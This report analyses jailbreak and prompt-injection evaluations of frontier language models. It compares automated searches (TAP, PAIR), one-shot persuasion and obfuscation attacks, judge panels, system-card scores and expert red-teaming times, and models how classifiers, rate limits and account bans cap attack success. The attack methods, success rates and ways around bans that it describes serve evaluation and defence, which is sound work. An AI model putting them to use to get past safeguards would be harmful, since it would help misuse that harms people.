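Nasr and colleagues argue that a failed attack never proves a defence robust. In their competition, people and the search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 20, with up to 800 queries each. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29, including the nine where the search had failed. The comparison was uneven because many people worked on each combination, while the search had a single run. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

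If a jailbreak search fails on all 100 requests in a random sample, the tester can be 95% confident that the same search, with the same budget, would succeed on no more than about 3% of similar requests. This limit doesn't apply to a larger budget, a different attack or a stronger attacker model.

A search's failure against a defended model is evidence for the defence only if the same search succeeds against the undefended model. The search broke every Gemini case without a defence and 71% with PIGuard, so its failures in the remaining 29% are evidence that PIGuard made the attack harder.

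## Automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) ran PAIR, TAP and two simpler attacks on newer models than those in the twelve-defence study. The resulting paper, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, uses 7,826 harmful requests, nearly 20 times as many as HarmBench's text set. According to AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026), the first version appeared on 15 June 2026. It covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Franco later added Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, and had a new panel of judges reassess the earlier results. The figures below come from the revised version unless noted otherwise.

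Most successes came in the first one or two steps of a search, and against Fable 5.1 a single persuasive prompt worked nearly as often as a full search. These two results give some reason to doubt that search magnifies small losses of refusal robustness.

### Four attacks

The attacker had only black-box access. The attacker model was an open-weight Qwen model altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Franco used it in four kinds of attack:

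- TAP had a branching factor of 3, a width of 4 and a depth of 3. A search that starts from one prompt can therefore send at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 queries per request, compared with 400 in the original paper.
- PAIR ran eight streams of up to 12 attempts, or at most 96 queries per request.
- Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP) recast each request once, using a strategy that people use to persuade one another. The attack ends there, whatever the target replies.
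- Static obfuscation applied six fixed transformations to the text of each request.

During the attacks, a scoring model rated the replies to guide the search and decide when to stop. Afterwards, five other models assessed every reply the scorer had flagged. Franco counted a reply as a success only if at least four of them judged it harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
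| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

These rates are shares of attempts. Under TAP, one attempt is a whole search on one request, so the rate is an ordinary ASR. Under static obfuscation, in the last row, each request counts as six attempts, one for each transformation. The six transformations together broke at most 1.0% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5, the shares if every success was on a different request. Search still broke far more requests, but on Opus 4.8 the ratio may be closer to eight to one than to the fifty to one implied by the table's rates.

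With so many requests, the choice of requests adds little uncertainty. The TAP results don't show a clear difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 (the 95% interval for the difference is −0.7 to 1.1 points if the runs are treated as independent), but Fable 5's rate is clearly lower.

The models had similar totals but very different weaknesses. With TAP and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers in 26.7% of attempts on phishing and ransomware and 21.9% on exploit development, while both Fable models were at or near zero on these subcategories. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, at 21.7%.

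Franco concludes that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable." That is true for an attacker who would accept any harmful answer. An attacker who wanted an answer to a particular request would usually have failed, because each attack failed on more than nine in ten requests. About a fifth of the requests also belong to a category that includes medical, legal and financial advice, where an answer can be poor without being dangerous.

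The PAIR results are incomplete. On Opus 4.8, PAIR covered 38 of the 55 subcategories and succeeded on 7.7% of the requests it tried. On Fable 5, it had succeeded on 4.7% of requests when a routing bug stopped it after 27 subcategories. Franco abandoned the Fable 5.1 run because of its cost. In the five categories that PAIR covered almost completely on Opus 4.8, it succeeded on 297 requests and TAP on 350, although PAIR could send four times as many queries. PAIR did better only on cybersecurity, where it succeeded on 18.5% of requests and TAP on 11.4%.

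### Half the successes came before any feedback

TAP's first round produced 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1, and its third round produced far fewer. The 477 is the total from the original judges, and the 670 also differs slightly from the 685 successes in the main results. PAIR's successes against Opus 4.8 were more spread out, but most still came in the first two attempts of a stream.

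About half of the successes came in TAP's first round, which sends at most three of the 24 possible prompts. The attacker model has not yet seen any reply from the target in that round, so these successes did not depend on feedback.

For Fable 5.1, the first round broke 4.7% of the requests and the full search broke 8.6%. If all requests were equally hard and every prompt had the same chance of success, 24 prompts would have broken about 32%. Many searches sent fewer than 24 prompts because of pruning, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 8.6% and 32%.

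The requests that remain after the first round are probably much harder than the rest, which would produce this pattern even if feedback helped. Feedback may also have done little to help this attacker model. Franco did not include a run without feedback, which could have distinguished between the two explanations.

Part of the pattern may also come from searches that ended early because the scorer flagged a reply that the judges later rejected. On Opus 4.8, at least one judge found harm in 10.39% of the TAP and persuasion attempts, but four judges agreed that there was harm in only 5.76%.

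A developer who tested only three prompts per request would have found about half of what the full TAP search found, so a loss of refusal robustness would be easier to detect with few attempts than the Best-of-N calculations suggest. But such a test can't show what happens over thousands of attempts, and Best-of-N broke many requests only after the first hundred attempts.

### Persuasion in a single prompt

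The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 does not fit the amplification account. The success rate of TAP rose by 3.7 percentage points (odds ratio 1.8), while that of one-shot persuasion rose by 7.2 points (odds ratio about 20). A developer who tested Fable 5.1 only with TAP would have seen a modest loss of robustness and missed the larger loss against persuasion.

Franco calls persuasion the strongest attack on Fable 5.1, but TAP broke more requests overall (685 compared with 597). Persuasion did better on criminal and economic requests, breaking 15.7% compared with TAP's 11.3%. It also did better than TAP's opening round, even though that round could send three prompts per request and persuasion sent only one. The kind of prompt therefore seems to have mattered more than the number.

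TAP's attacker model could in principle have written the same persuasive prompts, but it succeeded on fewer requests in its first round. This suggests that a search explores only the strategies its attacker model generates. A TAP search that began with persuasive prompts might beat both attacks, but Franco didn't test this. Franco also didn't report how many requests both attacks succeeded on. The share of requests that Fable 5.1 answered under at least one attack could therefore be anywhere from 8.8%, if the persuasion successes all overlapped with TAP's, to 16.4%, if none did.

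Franco's main conclusion, that adaptive attacks decisively beat static ones, is somewhat too broad. Persuasion rewrites each request but doesn't respond to the target, so it isn't adaptive in the sense used here. The attacks that failed were six particular transformations, and other stored attacks still worked. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The number was 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Hall counts techniques, not requests. The figure of 11 is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN finished testing Fable 5. The count is consistent with Franco's finding that Fable 5 was more robust than Opus 4.8.

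Franco gives no success rates for the 7,826 requests in their original wording, so the study can't show how much search or persuasion added to what a benchmark-only evaluation would have found.

### Declining to answer and resisting once engaged

An empty reply can never count as harmful, and the three models returned empty replies at very different rates. Franco therefore also calculated success rates among the attempts that received some text. If a is the share of attempts answered and s is the success rate among those, then

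ASR = a × s.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts answered, TAP and persuasion together | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Attempts answered, TAP alone (implied by the rates) | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| TAP success among answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion success among answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

If Fable 5 had answered as many TAP attempts as Opus 4.8 and kept its own value of s, its ASR would have been 8.2%, close to Opus 4.8's 8.5%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under search comes largely from declining to engage. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the answer rate accounts for about three fifths of the TAP difference on a logarithmic scale. The persuasion gap hardly changes, so Franco treats it as a real loss of robustness.

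The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is flawed. Franco describes the persuasion gap as a difference among prompts that all the models answered, but each model's rate covers only the prompts it answered, and those sets can differ in difficulty.

They can also differ in how refusals appear. A written refusal counts as an answered attempt, but an empty reply does not. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful prompts, give harmful answers to eight and decline the other 92. If one writes out all its refusals, the attack success rate among answered attempts is 8%. If the other returns nothing for 42 of the prompts, the rate is 8 out of 58, or 14%. The second model looks less robust by this measure, although both gave the same number of harmful answers.

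Something like this probably happened in Franco's tests. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, safety classifiers can decline a request before the model produces any output, leaving the reply empty. The page lists Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 among the models with such classifiers, but not Opus 4.8. But classifiers can't explain every empty reply, because Opus 4.8 also returned nothing on about 16% of TAP attempts. In some of those attempts, TAP may have had no prompts left to send after deleting the off-topic ones.

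Evaluators of Fable 5's capabilities ran into the same difficulty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes one case in which the company Vals AI tested the model on graduate-level science questions, some of which the classifiers blocked. Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures.

The classifiers can also make s lower than it would be without them. If they block the prompts most likely to produce harmful answers, the remaining prompts are milder. The nearly equal TAP rates for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 could result from two biases that happen to cancel out.

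Even the persuasion gap could be due entirely to the filters. Fable 5 left about 3,000 of the persuasion attempts unanswered, and all 597 of the requests that Fable 5.1 answered harmfully could in theory be among them. That would require a remarkably accurate filter, so the models themselves probably account for part of the gap. A fairer test would send both models the same prompts, compare results only on requests that both answered, and record classifier blocks separately from written refusals.

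An empty reply is as useless to an attacker as a written refusal, so the original ASR is the right measure of what an attack achieved. The success rate among answered attempts, s, is useful for estimating what would happen if a developer loosened the filter. If Fable 5 had answered 73% of TAP attempts, as Fable 5.1 did, and s had stayed at 9.74%, its ASR would have been 7.1% instead of 5.0%, without any change to the model's weights.

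In a post about Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that its classifiers block out of caution, including some harmless ones. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Franco did not measure how many harmless requests each model refused, so the study shows the benefit of declining more often but not the drawback.

### Five judges instead of three

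In the first version of the study, Franco used three judges and required two to agree. One of the three confirmed 99% to 100% of the replies it judged, so a reply usually needed only one vote from the other two. The revision replaced this panel with five models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra Pro, and required four votes. On the same attempts, TAP's success rate fell from 11.51% to 8.52% for Opus 4.8 and from 6.10% to 5.02% for Fable 5. PAIR successes against Fable 5 rose from 162 to 177, so the new panel was not stricter about every kind of reply.

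The revision also shows what would happen under other rules. These are the rates for TAP and persuasion combined:

| Judges required to agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate when one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest when the rule requires three or more.

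According to Franco, requiring five votes instead of four cuts every model's rate by a similar factor, but the factors in the table are 4.2 for Opus 4.8, 3.3 for Fable 5 and 2.0 for Fable 5.1. The judges evidently disagreed more about Opus 4.8's replies than about Fable 5.1's. Franco takes the widening gap between the two Fable models as a sign that the harm is real, which is plausible, but a difference in how the models write could also widen the gap. The strictest judge confirmed only 20% of the flagged replies and the most lenient 66.5%, so the unanimous rates depend heavily on the strictest judge.

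The panel can remove the scorer's false positives but can't recover harmful replies that the scorer missed, so in that respect the reported rates are lower bounds. No one has checked a large sample of the TAP and persuasion results by hand. Franco read a small sample of persuasion replies from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth of them opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark and then supplied the harmful content, so a person who read only the openings would have wrongly overruled the judges on those replies.

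The five judges may also share mistakes, which a vote can't correct. Gao found that adding text around a reply without changing its harmful content fooled every language-model judge in the test but barely affected a classifier trained for the task. But Gao's language-model judges were much smaller than Franco's.

### What else changed between the tests

Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Fable 5.1 with a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model. In the TAP test on Fable 5.1, the attacker model was also the scorer, while a separate model did the scoring in the other tests. This could have changed which prompts the search developed and which replies reached the panel.

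Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve that gives a rough idea of how much the new attacker model could matter. On that curve, an attacker model that scored 77% on MMLU-Pro instead of 70% would account for the whole difference in TAP's success rate between the two Fable models. Accounting for the difference in the persuasion attack's success rate would require a score of 93% instead of 70%. The curve was fitted to data from other targets and doesn't cover this persuasion attack, but it suggests that a better attacker model could easily explain the TAP result but probably not the persuasion result.

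Franco argues that the attacker model is unlikely to explain everything, partly because the two Qwen models are similar in size and origin. A stronger attacker also shouldn't make a target look safer, but TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. This is good evidence that Anthropic improved the model or its filters in that area, though it doesn't show how large the attacker's effect was in other areas.

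The remaining reason is that a stronger attacker should help about equally with every attack. Franco reports a 16-fold gap between the Fable models under persuasion, but a gap of "exactly zero" among answered attempts under TAP. But the study's results give TAP rates of 9.74% and 12.07% among answered attempts, with a 95% interval for the difference of about 1.1 to 3.6 points. The persuasion rates also give an 18-fold gap. The premise is doubtful too, because a better writer might help most in an attack that depends on a single prompt. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size, and says that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question.

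Fable 5 has changed since June. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that the model had returned with a new classifier. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Franco's original Fable 5 results predate the classifier, so they may not describe the service customers use now.

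No independent group appears to have repeated Franco's tests, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have responded to them publicly. When the company responded to a different jailbreak claim in June, a spokesperson said that nearly all language models can be coaxed past their conversational refusals and that this limitation is long-standing, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. In Anthropic's view, a true jailbreak would have to defeat the separate classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack.

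Franco's cybersecurity results are consistent with the claim that the classifiers add protection. TAP succeeded on 83 cybersecurity requests against Opus 4.8, but on only four against Fable 5 and eight against Fable 5.1. Anthropic's definition would exclude many of the other successes, because Franco's judges assessed whether a reply was harmful, not whether it gave an attacker something new. Such replies can still do damage, for example by explaining how to manipulate a vulnerable person, even if similar advice is available elsewhere.

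Franco cautions that the tests did not model production safeguards such as system prompts, output filters and monitoring, which would lower real-world success rates. If classifiers caused many of the empty replies, the tests on the Fable models already included part of that protection. They did not account for the possibility that a provider would notice thousands of harmful requests from one customer and close the account.

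## Deployed systems: attempt curves, expert hours and limits on search

A commercial provider may supplement the model's own refusals by running classifiers on prompts and replies, limiting how fast customers can send requests, and closing the accounts of customers who repeatedly ask for harmful help. In most of the tests described so far, the tester chose the query budget. In deployment the provider can restrict it, which may prevent a small loss of refusal robustness from causing a large rise in attack success.

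### Scores on direct requests

Developers report direct-request results in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic sends each model requests that clearly break its usage policy and reports the share that receive a harmless reply:

| Model | Harmless replies |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 99.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% |

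The first figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* of August 2025. The second comes from *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, which describes the test as saturated. The last two come from hugobowne's *Section 8*, which summarizes part of the Mythos Preview card. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had also kept a high rate of harmless replies.

When scores are near 100%, a small drop can mean a large relative increase in failures. Mythos Preview scored 1.4 points below Opus 4.6, but its failure rate was nearly three times as high (2.2% compared with 0.8%). If that increase applied evenly to every request, it would help an attacker about as much as nearly tripling the query budget. Part of the difference may come from changes to the test, because Anthropic added a category of requests and reorganised others for the Mythos card.

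### GPT-6 Astra with one attempt and with many

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers three kinds of test on the same model: ordinary harmful prompts, stored jailbreaks, and an adaptive attack scored by number of attempts. OpenAI ran all three without its production classifiers. These are the shares of safe replies in the first two, for Astra and its predecessor:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
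|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, severe biological risks | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Stored jailbreaks, severe biological risks | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Stored jailbreaks, cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

(The ordinary prompts include some from red-teaming, so they are probably harder than plain direct requests.)

On severe biological risks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 5.7% of the ordinary prompts and 89.7% of the stored jailbreaks. The gap exaggerates Sol's weakness, because OpenAI's attacker models had written the jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra's failure rate rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%. OpenAI had trained Astra against some of the same attackers, but half the stored jailbreaks came from an attacker it had kept out of training. The published scores combine the two halves, so they don't show how much of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

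Astra's 1.8% is a single-attempt score, so it doesn't determine how often repeated attempts would succeed. Within 100 attempts at each biological request, an attacker would succeed on 84% of them if all were equally hard, but on only 1.8% if Astra always failed on the same few requests and never on the others.

In the adaptive test, an attacker model probes Astra over several turns and adjusts its strategy to the answers. OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts, so the score is 1 − ASR@n. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those in its training. But the card plots the curves without stating the values, which makes them hard to compare with other developers' results.

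An attacker can also choose the model with the weakest refusals among those that are capable enough. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, refused 73.0% of the severe biological jailbreaks. If all requests were equally hard, one attempt on Luna would be equivalent to about 17 on Astra. Luna is less capable, but OpenAI still treats it as "High capability" in biology and cybersecurity.

Robustness can also fall from one version to the next. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance." OpenAI noticed the loss before release, but Mowshowitz describes the repair as partial.

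### Attempt curves for prompt injection

Some published attempt curves concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the user may have asked for nothing harmful, and the model fails by obeying the wrong person rather than by answering a request it should have refused.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* gives success rates for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. These are most likely prompt-injection results, so comparing the 63.0% with the model's 99.78% on direct requests would not isolate the effect of repeated attempts.

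If each attempt had a 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, the attacker would have succeeded in 38% of scenarios within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured figures on the curve are lower, especially at 100, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others. In a separate test of computer use, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack even after 200 attempts.

The security company Gray Swan estimated a prompt-injection success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test with safeguards enabled on Astra, unlike the jailbreak tests, which is another reason not to combine the two sets of results.

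### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests without being redesigned for each one. This differs from an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of requests for which an attack succeeds within a fixed budget.

The two measures can rank models differently on safety. An automated search might succeed on few requests because its attacker model never tries the right strategy, while an expert finds a universal jailbreak for the same target in an hour. Another model might answer harmful requests on one neglected subject, which would raise its ASR without giving the attacker a method that works on other subjects.

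Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI needed rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations. For certain kinds of request, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. AISI has nevertheless found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

The time needed to jailbreak a model varies with the provider and the subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team said that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Companies have focused on defending against a subset of misuse requests, and the team needed only about ten minutes for some requests outside it. A single time for a model can therefore hide large differences between subjects, as can an average attack success rate.

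The most recent value, from May 2026, is about six hours. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team took that long to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The article gives this as the time to break one system's safeguards on one subject, so it may not be directly comparable with the times for universal jailbreaks.

Expert hours also can't be converted into a query budget. Automated search programs have defeated the safeguards of some deployed systems, and the AISI team uses them too. The Star describes one that sent thousands of prompts to a system until the system gave dangerous information it had first refused to give. At one prompt a second, a program could send 21,600 in six hours. The number of expert hours also depends on the skill of one team and on its tools, which improve over time. A newer model that takes as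 long to break as an older one may therefore be more robust.

### Classifiers and rate limits

OpenAI describes its safeguards in *Path to Astra* as layers: the model's refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection and disruption of misuse after the event. For an attack to succeed, the model has to give a harmful answer and the classifiers have to let it through. If m is the chance of a harmful answer and f is the chance that the classifiers miss it, then

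p = m × f.

For example, if the model answers 2% of disguised requests (m) and the classifiers miss 5% of those answers (f), p is 0.1%. A change that triples m also triples p, provided f stays the same. Good classifiers make a loss of refusal robustness less dangerous in absolute terms, but p still rises by the same factor.

In this formula, f has to be the classifiers' miss rate on answers that the model gives. A disguise that misleads the model may also mislead the classifiers. If they miss half of those answers instead of 5%, p rises tenfold to 1%. OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely.

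In Astra's two-tier system, a fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block a reply. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the activations of the model writing the reply and can pause the output until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

A test by SecureBio, a nonprofit research organisation, gives some idea of the combined effect. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biological requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. Even with the safeguards, the 82.9% refusal rate is far below the 99.8% in OpenAI's own test of severe biological risks. The two tests used different requests, and SecureBio has noted that replies it doesn't count as refusals can vary widely in risk. Still, the gap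 shows that a direct-request score depends heavily on who decides what the model should refuse.

A rate limit leaves p unchanged but slows the search. If a service allowed 100 attempts a day, the 10,000 attempts in the longest Best-of-N tests would take 100 days for a single request. The provider might fix the weakness or replace the model in that time.

### A 5% chance of losing the account

Account bans have a different effect, because they can end the search altogether. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failed attempt has a probability q of ending the account. The attacker reaches another attempt only if the last one failed and the account survived, which happens with probability

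r = (1 − p)(1 − q).

The chance of success within N attempts is then

p × (1 − r^N) / (1 − r).

As N grows, r^N shrinks towards zero and the chance of success levels off at

p / (p + q − pq).

With q at 5%, the results are:

| Maximum attempts | p = 1%, no bans | p = 1%, with bans | p = 3%, no bans | p = 3%, with bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% | 26.3% | 21.3% |
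| 100 | 63.4% | 16.8% | 95.2% | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 16.8% | over 99.9% | 38.2% |

When p is 1%, the search lasts about 17 attempts on average before it succeeds or the account is closed, so an attacker allowed 1,000 attempts has almost no better chance of success than one allowed 100.

Bans also limit how far search can amplify a small loss of refusal robustness. Without bans, tripling p from 0.1% to 0.3% can add as much as 38.5 percentage points to the chance of success on a single request. With a 5% chance of a ban after each failure, the ceiling on that chance still nearly triples, but only from 2.0% to 5.7%, a gain of less than four points. To cancel the effect of a rise in p from 1% to 3%, the provider would have to raise the chance of a ban, q, from 5% to about 15%.

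In real enforcement, q varies. OpenAI says repeated attempts at certain dangerous tasks can count against an account, so q may rise as a search continues. OpenAI may also switch a suspicious account to a more restrictive setting before banning it. Astra then refuses a wider range of requests, which lowers p. Both changes would make success level off earlier than in the table. Spacing out attempts or mixing them with ordinary use could have the opposite effect.

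A provider can't simply raise q until attacks become hopeless, because its detectors will flag harmless users too. If legitimate security researchers had a 0.1% chance of losing their accounts with each question, about 39% would lose them within 500 questions. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and offers verified researchers separate access programmes.

OpenAI expects someone trying to cause biological harm to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it is less worried about a single reply getting past one layer. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers from the same account and has to search for each one separately, with a 1% chance of success per attempt. The chance of getting all ten before a ban is 0.168^10, or less than one in ten million. A universal jailbreak that works 80% of the time raises that chance to about 88%, assuming that successful attempts never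 trigger a ban. This is a good reason to measure universal jailbreaks separately from success on individual requests.

### More accounts and open models

A ban stops an account, but the attacker can open another. The formula for repeated attempts then applies to whole accounts. If each account gives a 16.8% chance of success before it closes, four are enough for a better than even chance, and ten give about 84%. Using multiple accounts therefore restores much of the number of attempts that bans took away, so a small change in p matters again. For an even chance of success on a request, the attacker would need 35 accounts at a p of 0.1% and 12 if p rose to 0.3%.

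The calculation assumes that the provider treats the accounts as unrelated. If the provider can link them by payment details or similar prompts, it may close the rest when it closes one. Identity checks make each new account more expensive. Services that resell access to a model complicate enforcement because one company's account may carry requests from thousands of people. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each end user's traffic so that OpenAI can act against the attacker alone.

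An attacker who runs an open-weight model needs no account and can make as many attempts as their hardware allows, with no external classifier, rate limit or ban. They can also use attacks that need the weights, such as GCG. If the open model can give the harmful answer, the safeguards on commercial services do not prevent that attacker from getting it.

An attacker can also practice on an open model, searching offline and saving the prompts that work, so that they make only a few attempts on the commercial service. How well this works depends on how similar the models are. In the TAP experiments, prompts found on GPT-4 Turbo usually worked on GPT-4o but rarely on Claude 3 Opus. An open model alone also lacks the provider's private classifiers, so the attacker still has to do some of the search on the real service, where each failure carries a risk.

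### Whether the answers are useful

An attacker who gets past every safeguard may still receive a wrong answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) proposes a way to measure this. The researchers take questions with checkable answers, such as school mathematics problems, and make a model refuse them, for example through its system prompt. They then jailbreak the model and compare its accuracy with that of the original, which never refused. Counting only the cases where the jailbreak worked, the tax is

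(original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy.

If the original model answers 90% of the questions correctly and the jailbroken one 60%, the tax is one third. An ASR based on HarmBench's classifier would not show the difference, because the classifier doesn't test whether an answer works.

In the calculations above, a tax of one third is equivalent to lowering p by a third, and an attacker could offset it with about 50% more attempts. That works only if the attacker can recognise a correct answer. An attacker can test code by running it, but a novice may be unable to tell a sound laboratory procedure from a plausible mistake. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If a task has ten steps and the attacker can't check any of them, 90% accuracy per step gives a 35% chance of getting them all right, while 60% accuracy gives a 0.6% chance.

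School mathematics may be a poor guide to how a jailbreak affects performance on dangerous tasks. OpenAI tests this more directly for cybersecurity, rating a jailbreak by how much forbidden help it unlocks and how much of the model's ability survives. It measures the surviving ability with ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. Astra scores 100% without a jailbreak, though OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in its training data.

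OpenAI tried previously reported jailbreaks on Astra with its safeguards in place, and none produced a qualifying exploit on this benchmark. This result doesn't show whether the safeguards blocked the attempts or the jailbreaks made the model's work worse. Four outside companies also found no jailbreak that both unlocked forbidden help and preserved the model's ability, even though OpenAI told them which safeguard had blocked each attempt.

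OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added safeguards against them. The search had advantages that outsiders lack, including access to the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. One measured part of the search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computation on A100-class chips, or about 23 years on a single chip, counting only the model under attack.
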